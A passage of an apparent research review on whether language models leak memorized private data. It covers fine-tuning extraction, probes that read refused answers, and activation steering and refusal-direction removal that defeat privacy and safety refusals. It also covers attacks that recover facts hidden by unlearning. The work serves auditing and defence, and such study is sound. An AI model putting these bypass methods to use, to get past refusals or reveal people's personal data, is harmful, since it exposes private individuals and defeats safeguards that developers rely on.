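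The paper also presents its results as evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can expose pretraining data. That is an extrapolation, because the researchers put all the addresses into the fine-tuning data after checking that the original models did not already produce them. The Enron results for DeepSeek-V3.1 support the claim more directly.

Borkar and colleagues also tested deletion by removing every address they had extracted, fine-tuning the original model again on the remaining data, and repeating the same 25,000 prompts. The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but new ones did, and it took four rounds of deletion and retraining before the prompts extracted no more. Because retraining always causes some random variation, they compared the results with five models retrained on the full data. The models trained after a deletion still produced more new addresses. Most of these were addresses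 that the first model had come close to reproducing. Retraining a model to honor one person's deletion request can therefore increase the risk that other people's addresses are exposed.

### Fine-tuned chatbots and whole books

The Enron experiment used models that anyone can download. For closed models, the best evidence that harmless-looking fine-tuning brings out memorized text comes from novels and memoirs. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through OpenAI's and Google's own services, and DeepSeek-V3.1 through a separate one. They trained the models to expand a detailed plot summary into a passage in a given author's style, an ability that a company selling writing software might well want. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 other books and drew 100 outputs for each passage.

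Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o copied at most 26 consecutive words exactly. After fine-tuning, the longest exact copy from any of the models was more than 460 words. Models trained only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other writers, and in a test on one book, training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well. Training on short machine-written stories led to far less copying. Liu and colleagues infer that examples resembling the pretraining data restore access to memorized text. The Enron experiment loosely fits this idea, since most well-known facts will have appeared in the model's pretraining data, but the experiment rewarded the model's own answers and gave it no passages to imitate.

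The paper's main measure is coverage, the share of a book's words that fall within a matching run of at least five words in any of the outputs. GPT-4o averaged 7.36% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged 35.24% when the training and test books had the same author and 48.54% when they did not. The second figure is probably higher because that group contained more bestsellers, and popular books had higher coverage. For some books, coverage reached 85% to 90%.

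In September 2026, Cooper, a co-author of the study that extracted whole books from commercial chatbots, argued that these coverage figures are invalid. He objected to the five-word minimum and pointed out that the summaries reveal much of the wording. If a summary mentions two characters, a marsh and a late-night walk, a capable model may write the book's sentence about them without having memorized it. Liu and colleagues discard matching words that also appear in the summary as a run of five or more, but they still count matches that the model assembled from words scattered through the summary.

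By Cooper's figures, GPT-4o's score on *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4% after training on the machine-written stories, although its longest exact run stayed at 18 words. The paper reports coverage of 20% to 51% in 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, though no output in those cases matched more than 20 consecutive words of the requested passage. Cooper also estimated that the outputs from GPT-4o alone cost more than $11,000, and noted that nobody could put the fragments in order without owning the book.

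The current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* does not cite the critique, but two of its tests are relevant to it. In one, Liu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models' outputs for one book with the text of an unrelated book and found an average coverage of 11.10%. Chance matches therefore explain some of the scores, but not most of them. GPT-4o's 7.36% before fine-tuning is below this figure, so it is not evidence of memorization. But the test doesn't measure how much the summaries reveal about the text, because a summary of one book contains none of the characters or events of the other.

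In the second test, they checked whether summaries that shared more words with the original passage led to longer exact matches. The correlation was close to zero, so the summaries probably don't explain the long matches, but the test provides little evidence about the short ones that make up much of the coverage. Cooper would prefer to run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training data ended. Until someone does that, the coverage percentages are best treated as upper limits.

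The long passages are much better evidence. Cooper accepts that a model could not assemble a 200-word exact match from a summary, and a few such passages are enough to show that fine-tuning brought out text the model had memorized. How much of each book fine-tuning can bring out is still in dispute. For private data, whether it can bring out memorized text at all matters more than how much, since a phone number is only ten digits long and recovering one is enough to do harm.

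### What sellers of fine-tuning can claim

Before training on harmless facts, the models failed to give between 84.5% and 99.5% of the Enron addresses with up to ten tries per question, even though the archive is public and widely copied. A developer that offers only a chat window can cite this result to support a claim that ordinary users will seldom obtain a particular person's address, provided the developer has tested its own model in the same way.

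A privacy claim about the standard version of a model does not carry over to versions that customers have fine-tuned. The number of addresses recovered from DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 31 to 74 after training on examples that a privacy review would not have flagged. A company that sells fine-tuning would need to test each customer's model for memorized strings or limit its privacy claims to the standard version. Nobody has published the Enron experiment on a closed commercial model, so the size of the effect there is unknown. However, the book results show that closed models can also output memorized text after fine-tuning through the official service.

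The cost of the attack is unlikely to deter anyone. The training runs in the Enron study took the equivalent of about 210 hours on a single graphics processor in total, or about $630 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. An attacker who already knew which settings worked would need only one run. The researchers trained the two larger models on a managed service, so they did not need their own data center.

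Filters outside the model offer some protection, because fine-tuning doesn't change them. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, a recitation filter like the one Ahmed and colleagues encountered blocked many of the model's replies, which lowered coverage for some books. A provider could keep a similar filter for personal data on every customer's model, though it would have the same drawbacks as on ordinary chatbots.

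Accidental leaks may be a more common problem than attacks. A company that trains a model to answer trivia questions, or to draft messages from its own staff directory, has no reason to suspect that it has made strangers' addresses easier to obtain. Its customers may discover the leak before it does. Borkar and colleagues recommend that privacy audits cover all the data a model has ever trained on, not only the most recent batch.

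The same advice applies to developers that don't sell fine-tuning, because they themselves use reinforcement learning with checkable answers, often late in development. If a developer measures memorization after pretraining and then trains the model to reason better, the released model may output email addresses that the tested model did not.

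## Reading refused information from a model's internal activity

The Enron researchers could count an address only after a model had written it. Someone with the weights can inspect the model's hidden states, which it computes before it writes a word. Researchers have tried to read refused information from these states and to change them so that the model stops refusing.

### How a linear probe works

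In Google's Gemma 2 9B, each hidden state has 3,584 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₃₅₈₄h₃₅₈₄ + b

To train a probe, a researcher collects hidden states for examples with known answers, then uses regression to find the weights that bring the probe's predictions closest to those answers. The language model doesn't change. If the probe predicts a category, such as "refuses" or "answers", it converts the weighted sum into a probability.

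With 3,584 weights and only about 200 countries to learn from, a probe could fit any set of answers perfectly, even random ones. Researchers therefore penalize large weights or shorten the list of numbers before training the probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, compresses 2,048 numbers to 16. Researchers then test the probe on examples it has not seen, and often compare it with a probe trained on shuffled answers.

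A probe's high score on new examples shows that a simple formula can predict the answer from the hidden states, but not that the model uses the same information. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, a probe learned to distinguish passages that Pythia-70M had memorized from paraphrases it had not, and it also worked on new passages. The probe's weights define a direction, a fixed pattern of change across the numbers in a hidden state. When the researchers removed that direction at one layer, the probe lost most of its advantage there, but the model kept reciting the passages. Each token became at most 11% less likely on average.

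The same study ran its test on a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights, which had memorized nothing. The probe's average advantage over its baseline was still 0.188, more than half the trained model's 0.323. Much of the trained model's advantage therefore came from differences between the texts rather than from memorization.

A low probe score does not prove that a model lacks the information, because a probe can miss a detail that the model would recite if given the preceding text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people with randomly chosen details. When each person had one biography, the models memorized the text, but a probe reading the hidden state just after a person's name identified the employer only about 2% of the time. A probe reading the hidden state just before the employer's name appeared in the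 biography was almost always right. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, the probe was nearly always right from the person's name alone.

### Predicting answers a model refuses to give

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied questions that chat models tend to refuse, such as the average IQ of people in a given country or occupation. They used prompts that bypass refusal to get each model's numerical answers. They then had each model read a neutral sentence that mentioned only the country or occupation, and trained a probe to predict the model's answer from the hidden state at the end of that sentence.

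For gemma-2-9b-it, the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's answers was around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the answers. The correlations were lower for two smaller models, though many were still around 0.6.

These correlations are high but fall well short of exact recovery. If a model's answers typically vary by 10 points around their average, a probe with a correlation of 0.7 still misses by about 7 points, and one with 0.9 by about 4. Shrivastava and Holtzman also report the layer that scored best on the test data, which somewhat inflates the correlations.

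The probes predicted the model's opinions, not memorized strings. Many of the questions have no reliable true answer, and Shrivastava and Holtzman say they endorse none. The hidden state for a country probably encodes its wealth and region, and a probe could use these to predict the model's opinion about IQ even if the model had never encoded an IQ figure. No such clues exist for a random phone number. The probes were also less accurate for politicians and invented names, the two groups closest to private individuals, than for countries and occupations.

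The most relevant experiment for refusal training compares each chat model with its base model, the version before chat training. Shrivastava and Holtzman trained probes on the base model, which directly answers questions the chat model refuses, and applied them unchanged to the chat model. On many questions, particularly about countries, these probes predicted the chat model's hidden answers about as well as probes trained on the chat model itself, but on others they did much worse. Where they worked well, chat training had apparently left the relevant part of the hidden states in place. This undercuts any claim that a model has lost an opinion because it declines to express it, but it is only indirect evidence about whether private strings remain after refusal training.

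Shrivastava and Holtzman also asked the chat models which of two countries or occupations ranked higher, again bypassing refusal. On two of the occupation questions, the models' rankings correlated with the probe's predictions at above 0.7. They take this as a sign that the models use the information the probe reads. However, the rankings and the predictions could both depend on some other feature of the hidden states, and they did not change the hidden states to test this.

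Studies in which models are told to avoid a topic provide even less evidence about what the models have memorized. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told models not to mention a concept and found that probes could still detect it in the models' internal activity. But the instruction had just named or described the concept, so the probes could have detected it even if the models had memorized nothing about it.

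### Steering models past privacy refusals

Researchers can also change the hidden states and see what the model then writes, a technique called steering. *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage* (Nakka, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests steering on questions about the sexual orientation of 863 public figures. Without steering, seven open chat models answered between 1.5% and 84% of the questions, depending on the model.

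In three of the models, Nakka and colleagues trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads to predict whether the model would disclose an answer or refuse, not to recover the personal information itself. They then shifted the outputs of the most predictive heads away from refusal and asked the model again about people whose information it had not disclosed.

| Model | People tested | Disclosure in at least one setting | Disclosures judged factual in at least one setting |
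|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 769 | 628 (82%) | 505 (80%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 301 | 289 (96%) | 260 (90%) |
| GLM-4 9B | 264 | 212 (80%) | 146 (69%) |

The disclosure rates are fairly good evidence that steering overcomes privacy refusals. Nakka and colleagues tried 66 combinations of steering strength and number of attention heads and counted an attack as successful if any combination worked, but an attacker with the model's weights could also try them all. Before steering, some replies were vague or said the information was unavailable, so not every success reversed a refusal.

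The factual rates are much weaker evidence of memorization. The correct answers for most people fall into a few categories, so a model that gives different answers under different settings will often be right at least once. An attacker would not know which answer to believe. A model that always gave the most common answer would also be right about everyone it applied to, and that answer was correct in one of the three examples the paper prints. The paper does not compare the rates with a guessing baseline.

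GPT-4o-mini judged whether the disclosures were factual, but it could be wrong about the same people. It also considered the whole reply, so it may have counted a disclosure as factual because of a correct detail about something else. The researchers then checked answers by hand until they had confirmed ten people for each model. They do not report how many answers they rejected, so the checks give no error rate.

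Some of the confirmed replies also named the person's partner, which is much harder to guess, so they are the best evidence that the refusals had been hiding memorized information. But far more web pages are likely to mention a public figure's partner than a private person's phone number. The study weakens the claim that refusal keeps personal information from people who have the model's weights. It doesn't affect claims about users of a closed chatbot, who can't alter its hidden states.

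### Removing the refusal direction

Steering can work because refusal takes a fairly simple form inside many models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's hidden states over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is the refusal direction. If r is this direction scaled to length 1, the formula for removing it from a hidden state h is

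h′ = h − (r · h) r

The formula deletes the part of the hidden state h that lies along the refusal direction r and leaves the rest. For example, if h has only two numbers, h = (3, 4), and r = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4).

In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing the refusal direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of a standard set of harmful requests, but only 22.6% when its default safety instructions were present. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each. Safety refusals are more like one another than like refusals over unclear requests or missing abilities. A direction calculated from harmful requests may therefore miss part of a privacy refusal.

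If training has hidden knowledge behind refusal, removing the refusal direction should bring that knowledge back. A 2026 study tested this on six versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each altered by a different unlearning method intended to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. The original model answered 73.2% of a set of four-option questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

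The researcher could remove the direction cleanly from only one version. That version's refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to zero, but its accuracy on the biology questions stayed at about 34%, and the margin of error excluded a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. As controls, the researcher removed a direction built the same way from other material and several random directions. None raised accuracy either.

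However, the unlearning method had hidden much of the knowledge by some means other than refusal. The researcher also removed a direction found by comparing the original and altered models' hidden states on biology text, an approach from the earlier analysis *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. Accuracy rose to 57.9%, recovering 61% of the accuracy lost in unlearning, while removing the control directions again had no significant effect. The 57.9% may overstate the recovery, because the model's explanations supported fewer than half of a sample of newly correct answers. But they also supported only about 60% of the answers that had been correct all along.

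Multiple-choice questions are also a poor way to look for knowledge behind a refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked two chat models the same hazardous questions with and without answer options. When the models had to reply with a single letter, they almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused without options. They answered these usually refused questions correctly about as often as the others. Removing the refusal direction had almost no effect on which letter they chose.

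Refusal is therefore unlikely to cause a low multiple-choice score, and removing refusal would probably not raise it. The 2026 test shows that refusal did not keep the biology score low, but it can't show whether refusal was hiding anything in open answers.

The version closest to refusal training had learned to reply "I don't know", but it no longer refused harmful requests, so the researcher had no refusal to remove. Its biology score had fallen to 34.9%, while Gu and colleagues' similarly trained models kept high multiple-choice scores. It also did much worse on a general exam than most other versions, so the training may have damaged it broadly. Removing the biology direction restored only 19% of the lost accuracy.

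Other methods seem to hide facts behind a single direction. *Red teaming LLM unlearning* describes a method that redirects hidden states toward "I don't know" replies, and reversing that shift restored about 45% of a set of invented facts. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* reports that one direction reversed much of the suppression of invented facts across several languages. Whether removing a direction recovers the data depends on how the training hid it, so one failed attempt isn't evidence that the data is gone.

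### Blocking personal data with sparse autoencoders

Developers could use hidden states for defense by finding and suppressing the activity that produces personal data. One tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large collection. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognizable thing, such as an email address, so that they can turn that feature down without affecting anything else. PrivacyScalpel, a 2025 method, reportedly used such features to reduce email leaks from 5.15% to zero while keeping over 99.4% of the model's performance.

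In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (November 2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues questioned the usual evidence for such methods, which is that the private string becomes less probable. They fine-tuned three open models on invented medical notes that ended with a name, patient number, phone number and email address. At each of three layers in each model, they looked for the feature whose suppression most reduced the probability of each kind of string, which gave 36 cases. As a control, they moved the hidden states equally far in random directions.

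17 of the 36 cases looked successful when judged by probability alone. Lee and colleagues also required that the true tokens fall in the model's ranking and that the chosen feature have at least five times the effect of a random direction on both measures. Only one case passed, a feature for names in Llama 3.1 8B. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, random directions reduced the probability more than the chosen feature did for all four kinds of string.

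The invented phone number from the start of this reference shows why a fall in probability is weak evidence. Suppose some disturbance lowers the probability of each correct digit from 0.98 to 0.70. The probability of the whole number then falls from 82% to 0.70^10, or about 3%, which is enough to pass the study's probability test. But each correct digit is still the most probable, so an attacker who supplies the opening words and uses greedy decoding still gets the full number.

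Almost any large disturbance can have this effect, because a model can recite a long string only if it gives each correct token a probability close to 1. The disturbance may also make the model worse at everything else. In two of the cases that failed the full test, the models' scores on medical and general exams fell by 12 to 34 percentage points, while in the successful case scores changed by at most one point.

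According to the study's appendix, the strings used for testing were not in the fine-tuning data, so the models can't have memorized them during fine-tuning. The results therefore don't show how well these features suppress memorized strings. They do strengthen the criticism of the probability test, because a method can pass it when there is no memorized string to suppress. A developer who claims to have blocked the source of a leak needs to compare the change with random changes and check the string's rank as well as its probability.

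### A probe for random private strings

None of these studies tests whether a probe can read random private strings before and after refusal training. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* comes closest, with a probe for memorized passages in Pythia-70M that scored 0.929 both before and after the model learned to refuse. But the study's threshold for ruling out chance is also 0.929, the score that only about 5% of probes trained on shuffled labels exceed. The result can't show that refusal training preserved a trace, because the probe did not clearly detect one before the training.

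A better experiment could follow the design of Allen-Zhu and Li. A tester would invent several thousand people, give each a random ten-digit phone number, and include several differently worded texts about each person in a model's pretraining data. The tester would then train one probe per digit on the model's hidden states at the names of most of these people, and test the probes on the rest. The test must use held-out people because a probe could memorize the numbers of the people it was trained on. Guessing would get each digit right 10% of the time, and would rarely score above 13% with 500 held-out people.

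The tester would next train the model to refuse questions about phone numbers, with no real digits in the training data, and repeat the measurement. The probes trained before this step would show whether the digits were still encoded in the same way, and newly trained probes would show whether a simple formula could still read them at all. A comparison model that had never seen the numbers would receive the same refusal training, and probe accuracy on it should stay at 10%.

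If the new probes scored 95% both before and after refusal training, the training would have left the numbers readable in the model's internal activity. If their score fell to 10%, the tester would still need to try extracting the numbers by supplying the opening words, because the single-biography models recited details that a probe at the name could not find.

Such a probe would be more useful to an auditor than to most attackers. To train it, an attacker would need the weights and the correct phone numbers of many other people in the training data. Anyone with the weights can more easily supply the opening words and let the model complete the number.

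## Facts deleted from the weights by unlearning

Refusal training teaches a model what to reply, while most unlearning methods make the secret itself less probable, disturb the hidden states that lead to it, or rewrite the weights that seem to store it. These methods have a better chance of removing the secret, but they can also hide it in a new way. In Hu and colleagues' audit, gradient ascent pushed true postcodes so far down the model's ranking that an attacker could find them at the bottom.

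### Four ways to change the weights

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts twelve methods into three families. The first, which includes gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), changes the model's predictions on the forget set. The second, which includes representation misdirection (RMU), disrupts the model's hidden states. The third trains the model to reject the question. A fourth approach, direct weight editing, usually targets one fact at a time.

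Gradient ascent lowers log p, the logarithm of the recorded answer's probability. Because log p has no lower limit, training keeps changing the weights long after the model stops giving the answer.

NPO sets a limit by comparing p with p₀, the answer's probability in the original model. It minimizes

(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a setting. If r = p/p₀, the push on the weights is 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times as strong as in gradient ascent. At the start, r is 1 and the two methods push equally hard. Suppose β is 0.1 and each token of a 20-token answer has become ten times less likely. Then r is 10^−20, r^β is 0.01, and the push has fallen to about 2% of its original strength.

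RMU trains the model so that text on the unwanted topic produces a meaningless hidden state at a chosen layer, while other text produces nearly the same hidden state as before. Later layers then receive little usable information when the topic comes up, but the training doesn't directly target the facts or use the answer's probability.

Direct editing builds on research into where models seem to store facts. One method, ROME, changes the weights of a layer that helps the model recall a fact, just enough that a given sentence no longer leads to the old answer.

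### How TOFU and MUSE keep score

TOFU, the test with 200 invented authors, builds on Maini and colleagues' comparison of true and false answers. For each question, it computes a ratio of the probabilities the model gives to true and false answers. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of a model retrained without the chosen authors. The resulting p-value is called forget quality, and a high value means the test found no clear difference between the models.

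Finding no difference is weak evidence when there are few questions. The smallest forget set has two authors and 40 questions. At the pass mark of 0.1, the two sets of ratios can still pass with a widest gap of up to about 27 percentage points. With 400 questions, the limit is about 9 points.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested a method that adds a learned prefix to each prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Its forget quality fell from 0.266 with two authors in the forget set to 0.001 with 20, which they describe as a collapse as the set grows. But the average ratio barely changed, from 0.717 to 0.723. The method may have been equally poor both times, with only the larger test able to detect it.

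TOFU's second score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine measures of what the model can still do, so a zero on any one of them makes the score zero. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) reports these scores for Llama 3 8B with 20 authors to forget.

| Method | Utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.623 | 2 × 10^−15 |
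| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 1 × 10^−22 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on retained data | 0.587 | 3 × 10^−25 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.029 |
| UNLEARN | 0.605 | 0.257 |

Gradient ascent scores worse than no unlearning because forget quality falls with any difference from the retrained model, including when a true answer has become far too improbable. UNLEARN finds the part of the weights specific to the unwanted facts and subtracts it. Lizzo and Heck may have tuned it more carefully than the other methods because it is their own. Gupta and colleagues got a forget quality of 0.942 from NPO on a smaller Llama model, with a utility of 0.494. How much utility a method loses therefore depends heavily on the model and the settings.

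MUSE tests unlearning on news articles and books. It measures whether the model can still continue the unlearned text word for word and whether it can answer questions about it. The first measure is closer to the problem of a memorized phone number. MUSE also checks whether an outsider can tell that the text was once in the training data.

### Deleted answers in the middle layers

Patil and colleagues directly edited the weights of GPT-J and Llama 2 to delete single facts, then tried to recover them. In their example, the edited model no longer completes a sentence about the Autonomous University of Madrid with "Spain".

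Their first attack requires access to the weights. A model normally multiplies only its last hidden state by a fixed table of numbers to get scores for the next token. The attacker does the same with the hidden states of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. A deleted answer often ranks high in the middle layers and disappears by the last. The attacker collects the top tokens from several layers, or the tokens whose probability rises or falls most between consecutive layers.

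The second attack needs only query access. Another model rewrites the question in many ways, and the attacker samples the edited model's answers to each version. This can recover the deleted fact if the edit fails on even a few wordings.

With up to 20 candidates per fact, the logit lens attack found the deleted answer 38% of the time and rephrasing found it 29% of the time. Some of these successes may depend little on the deleted fact, because a list of 20 places for a university with Madrid in its name would probably include Spain anyway. The logit lens test used only answers one token long. Testing a phone number would require a different measure of success, since 20 candidates for one digit could include all ten digits.

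Patil and colleagues also found a partial defense. When they edited the middle layers as well as the final output, the success rate of the logit lens attack fell from 38% to 2.4%, with no further damage to the model's other knowledge. The edit also helped against a second attack on the hidden states, which they had not designed it to stop. A similar defense against rephrasing worked only when they edited so aggressively that the model lost other knowledge.

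### Retraining on some erased facts and testing others

A model that resists these attacks might still store the fact somewhere they don't reach. Fine-tuning is a stronger attack, but fine-tuning on the erased fact could teach the model that fact again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, solved this problem by dividing the facts to be unlearned into five groups of 157. They chose facts that give little information about one another, such as the years of different historical events. After applying an unlearning method to all five groups, they fine-tuned the model on four and tested it on the fifth.

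Knowing when one treaty was signed doesn't help anyone guess the year of an unrelated earthquake. So if training the model on four groups of facts raises its accuracy on the fifth well above guessing, the answers must have come from its weights. The unlearning method had hidden the facts, and the training made all five groups accessible again.

Deeb and Roger define removal in a way that fits this test. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning has removed the year, the finished weights should be no different, apart from the random variation in any training run. In their notation, where Y is the true answer, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method,

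I(U(θ); Y) = 0

which means that the weights after unlearning carry no information about the answer.

They report a recovery rate:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after fine-tuning ÷ original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning

Fine-tuning the original model in the same way controls for anything the training teaches about the test's format. If the original scores 80% and the unlearned model rises from 30% to 72%, the recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%. Guessing inflates this rate. The questions have four options, so a model that only guessed would score 25%, giving a recovery rate of 31% in this example.

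Deeb and Roger tested three methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient ascent combined with training on retained data, RMU, and training on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Even when they increased RMU's strength until accuracy on other material fell to 25%, fine-tuning brought back most of the unlearned years.

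They also built a harder case with random birth years for invented people. They taught a model the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the facts had to still be in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell from 98% to 35%, but fine-tuning on some of them raised accuracy on others to 83%.

The test can prove that a method hid facts but not that it removed them. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some would not reveal the rest. An outside attacker would need hundreds of other erased facts, 628 in these experiments. The developer who erased them has them, so the test suits an internal audit or a regulator with fine-tuning access.

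Deeb and Roger's split also answers a common objection to attacks on unlearned models, because they never show the model the facts they test. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that many tests add information to the model, so the tester can't tell whether the model recovered the knowledge or the test supplied it. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) raises a related problem with attacks in which a program adjusts the numbers fed into the model until it produces the target answer. The adjusted numbers may themselves contain the answer.

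### Facts from pretraining and facts added later

Deeb and Roger's one encouraging result also came from the random birthdays. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned the model on the birthdays first, because it could not have learned them in pretraining. The recovery rate was again high after RMU, but it stayed below 35% after the other two methods. Since guessing alone gives at least 25%, these two methods had either removed the birthdays or hidden them well enough to defeat this attack.

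Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that later training can easily reverse. Pretraining may spread a fact across more of the weights, since the fact appears in many contexts and the model then learns other things that build on it. If so, tests that add facts by fine-tuning, as TOFU does, can make an unlearning method look more effective than it would on a phone number learned from the web during pretraining.

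However, the two sets of facts in their comparison differed both in when the model learned them and in what kind of facts they were. The pretrained facts were mostly general knowledge with many supporting passages, while the birthdays were random. A phone number memorized in pretraining is also learned early, but like the birthdays it has no connection to anything else. The models that Wei and colleagues trained with planted biographies would allow a cleaner test, because they learned random codes during pretraining. A tester could erase 500 of the codes, fine-tune the model on 400 of those and try to extract the other 100.

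*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (October 2026) suggests why training on some facts can bring back others. It describes models that learned two sets of facts and then trained only on new ones. Recall of the old facts collapsed, then partly recovered as training on the same new facts continued, although the models never saw the old facts again. The study traces the collapse to a shift that moved the hidden states for all the old facts together, so undoing that one shift restores many facts at once. An unlearning method that hides a whole forget set in this way would have the same weakness.

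### Forgotten in English, not in Hindi

Lizzo and Heck tested whether forgetting in one language carries over to others. They applied UNLEARN to Llama 3 8B in one language at a time, using a translated version of TOFU. The table shows forget quality, where values above 0.1 pass.

| Language of the questions | Original model | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
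| English | 2 × 10^−15 | 0.257 | 0.002 |
| Spanish | 4 × 10^−13 | 0.197 | 0.00004 |
| Italian | 9 × 10^−17 | 0.249 | 0.0000009 |
| Hindi, native script | 8 × 10^−17 | 0.040 | 0.154 |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 8 × 10^−12 | 0.174 | 0.090 |

Unlearning done in English passed when tested in Spanish and Italian but failed in Hindi written in its native script. Unlearning done in Hindi failed in every other language, and narrowly failed even in Hindi written with Latin letters.

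A model can fail here without anyone extracting an answer, because a failure means only that it differs detectably from a retrained model. Damage could also cause such a difference. Unlearning in English reduced the model's utility by only 3% in English but by 31% in native-script Hindi, so the model may have failed in Hindi partly because it had become worse at Hindi. Lizzo and Heck have other evidence that some knowledge is specific to a language. When they removed the part of the weights that the languages share, the model forgot across languages, but removing the part specific to one language mainly affected that language.

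Gupta and colleagues found much less leakage when they translated the questions into seven languages. Across four unlearned models, 2.95% of replies counted as leaks, and none of the replies in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese did. They scored each reply by how many words it shared with a reference answer. If the reference was in English, a correct reply in another script would share almost no words with it, so the scoring may explain the lack of leaks in those three languages. They also didn't test the original model on the translated questions, which would have shown how many leaks this score can detect.

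A developer that erases someone's data in English can't assume that a question in Hindi will also fail to retrieve it. Neither study used phone numbers, which may behave differently from facts in sentences because their digits look the same in many languages.

### The best scores before an attack and the largest recoveries after it

Ataee and Triantafillou compared twelve unlearning methods by how they change a model internally in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (September 2026). They measured how sensitive the model's predictions were to each weight, before and after unlearning, on three kinds of text: the material to forget, closely related material and general text.

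They then briefly fine-tuned 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to see how much hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge would return. For each version, the table shows the share of accuracy lost to unlearning, both on the hazardous questions and on related subjects such as college biology, and how much accuracy on the hazardous questions returned after fine-tuning.

| Method | Lost on hazardous questions | Lost on related subjects | Regained after fine-tuning |
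|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% | 27.4 points |
| Adaptive RMU | 53.9% | 49.2% | 30.2 points |
| NPO | 29.4% | 16.4% | at least 5.9 points |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 57.4% | at most 1.2 points |

The two versions of RMU looked best before the attack, because they cut hazardous knowledge the most while leaving predictions on general text almost unchanged. But the attack also restored the most knowledge in these two versions. Gradient ascent had lowered accuracy to about the 25% expected from guessing, so the original model must have scored around 56%. By this rough calculation, RMU lowered accuracy to about 29% and the attack brought it back to about 56%, a nearly complete recovery.

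The attack recovered little after gradient ascent only because gradient ascent had broken the model, making it at least hundreds of times worse at predicting general text. A developer who reported the small recovery but not this damage would make the model look secure when it was unusable.

Three other methods had barely changed the model, and in those cases the same fine-tuning raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so it is unlikely that the fine-tuning simply taught new answers. A model that had never learned the material would have been a better control. Hazardous knowledge is also easier to reconstruct from related facts than a phone number is.

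Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had unlearned cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide it. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* that 14 of the study's 23 unlearned models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. It also reports that some models scored close to 25% when they had to pick a letter.

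Some methods had added something like a switch that disrupted the model's calculations when the input was about cybersecurity. Others, including gradient ascent and NPO, let the answer form in the middle layers and suppressed it near the final layer, much as in the models Patil and colleagues had edited. In a few models, the researchers reset several dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. Removing a single direction from the hidden states, the technique that others have used against refusal, also restored many answers in models altered by two of the methods.

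### What the 84.3% figure measures

These attacks require access to the weights or to fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested how much an attacker could recover with prompts alone. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) presented their study on November 30, and eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reported the next day that the researchers had recovered facts in up to 84.3% of tests.

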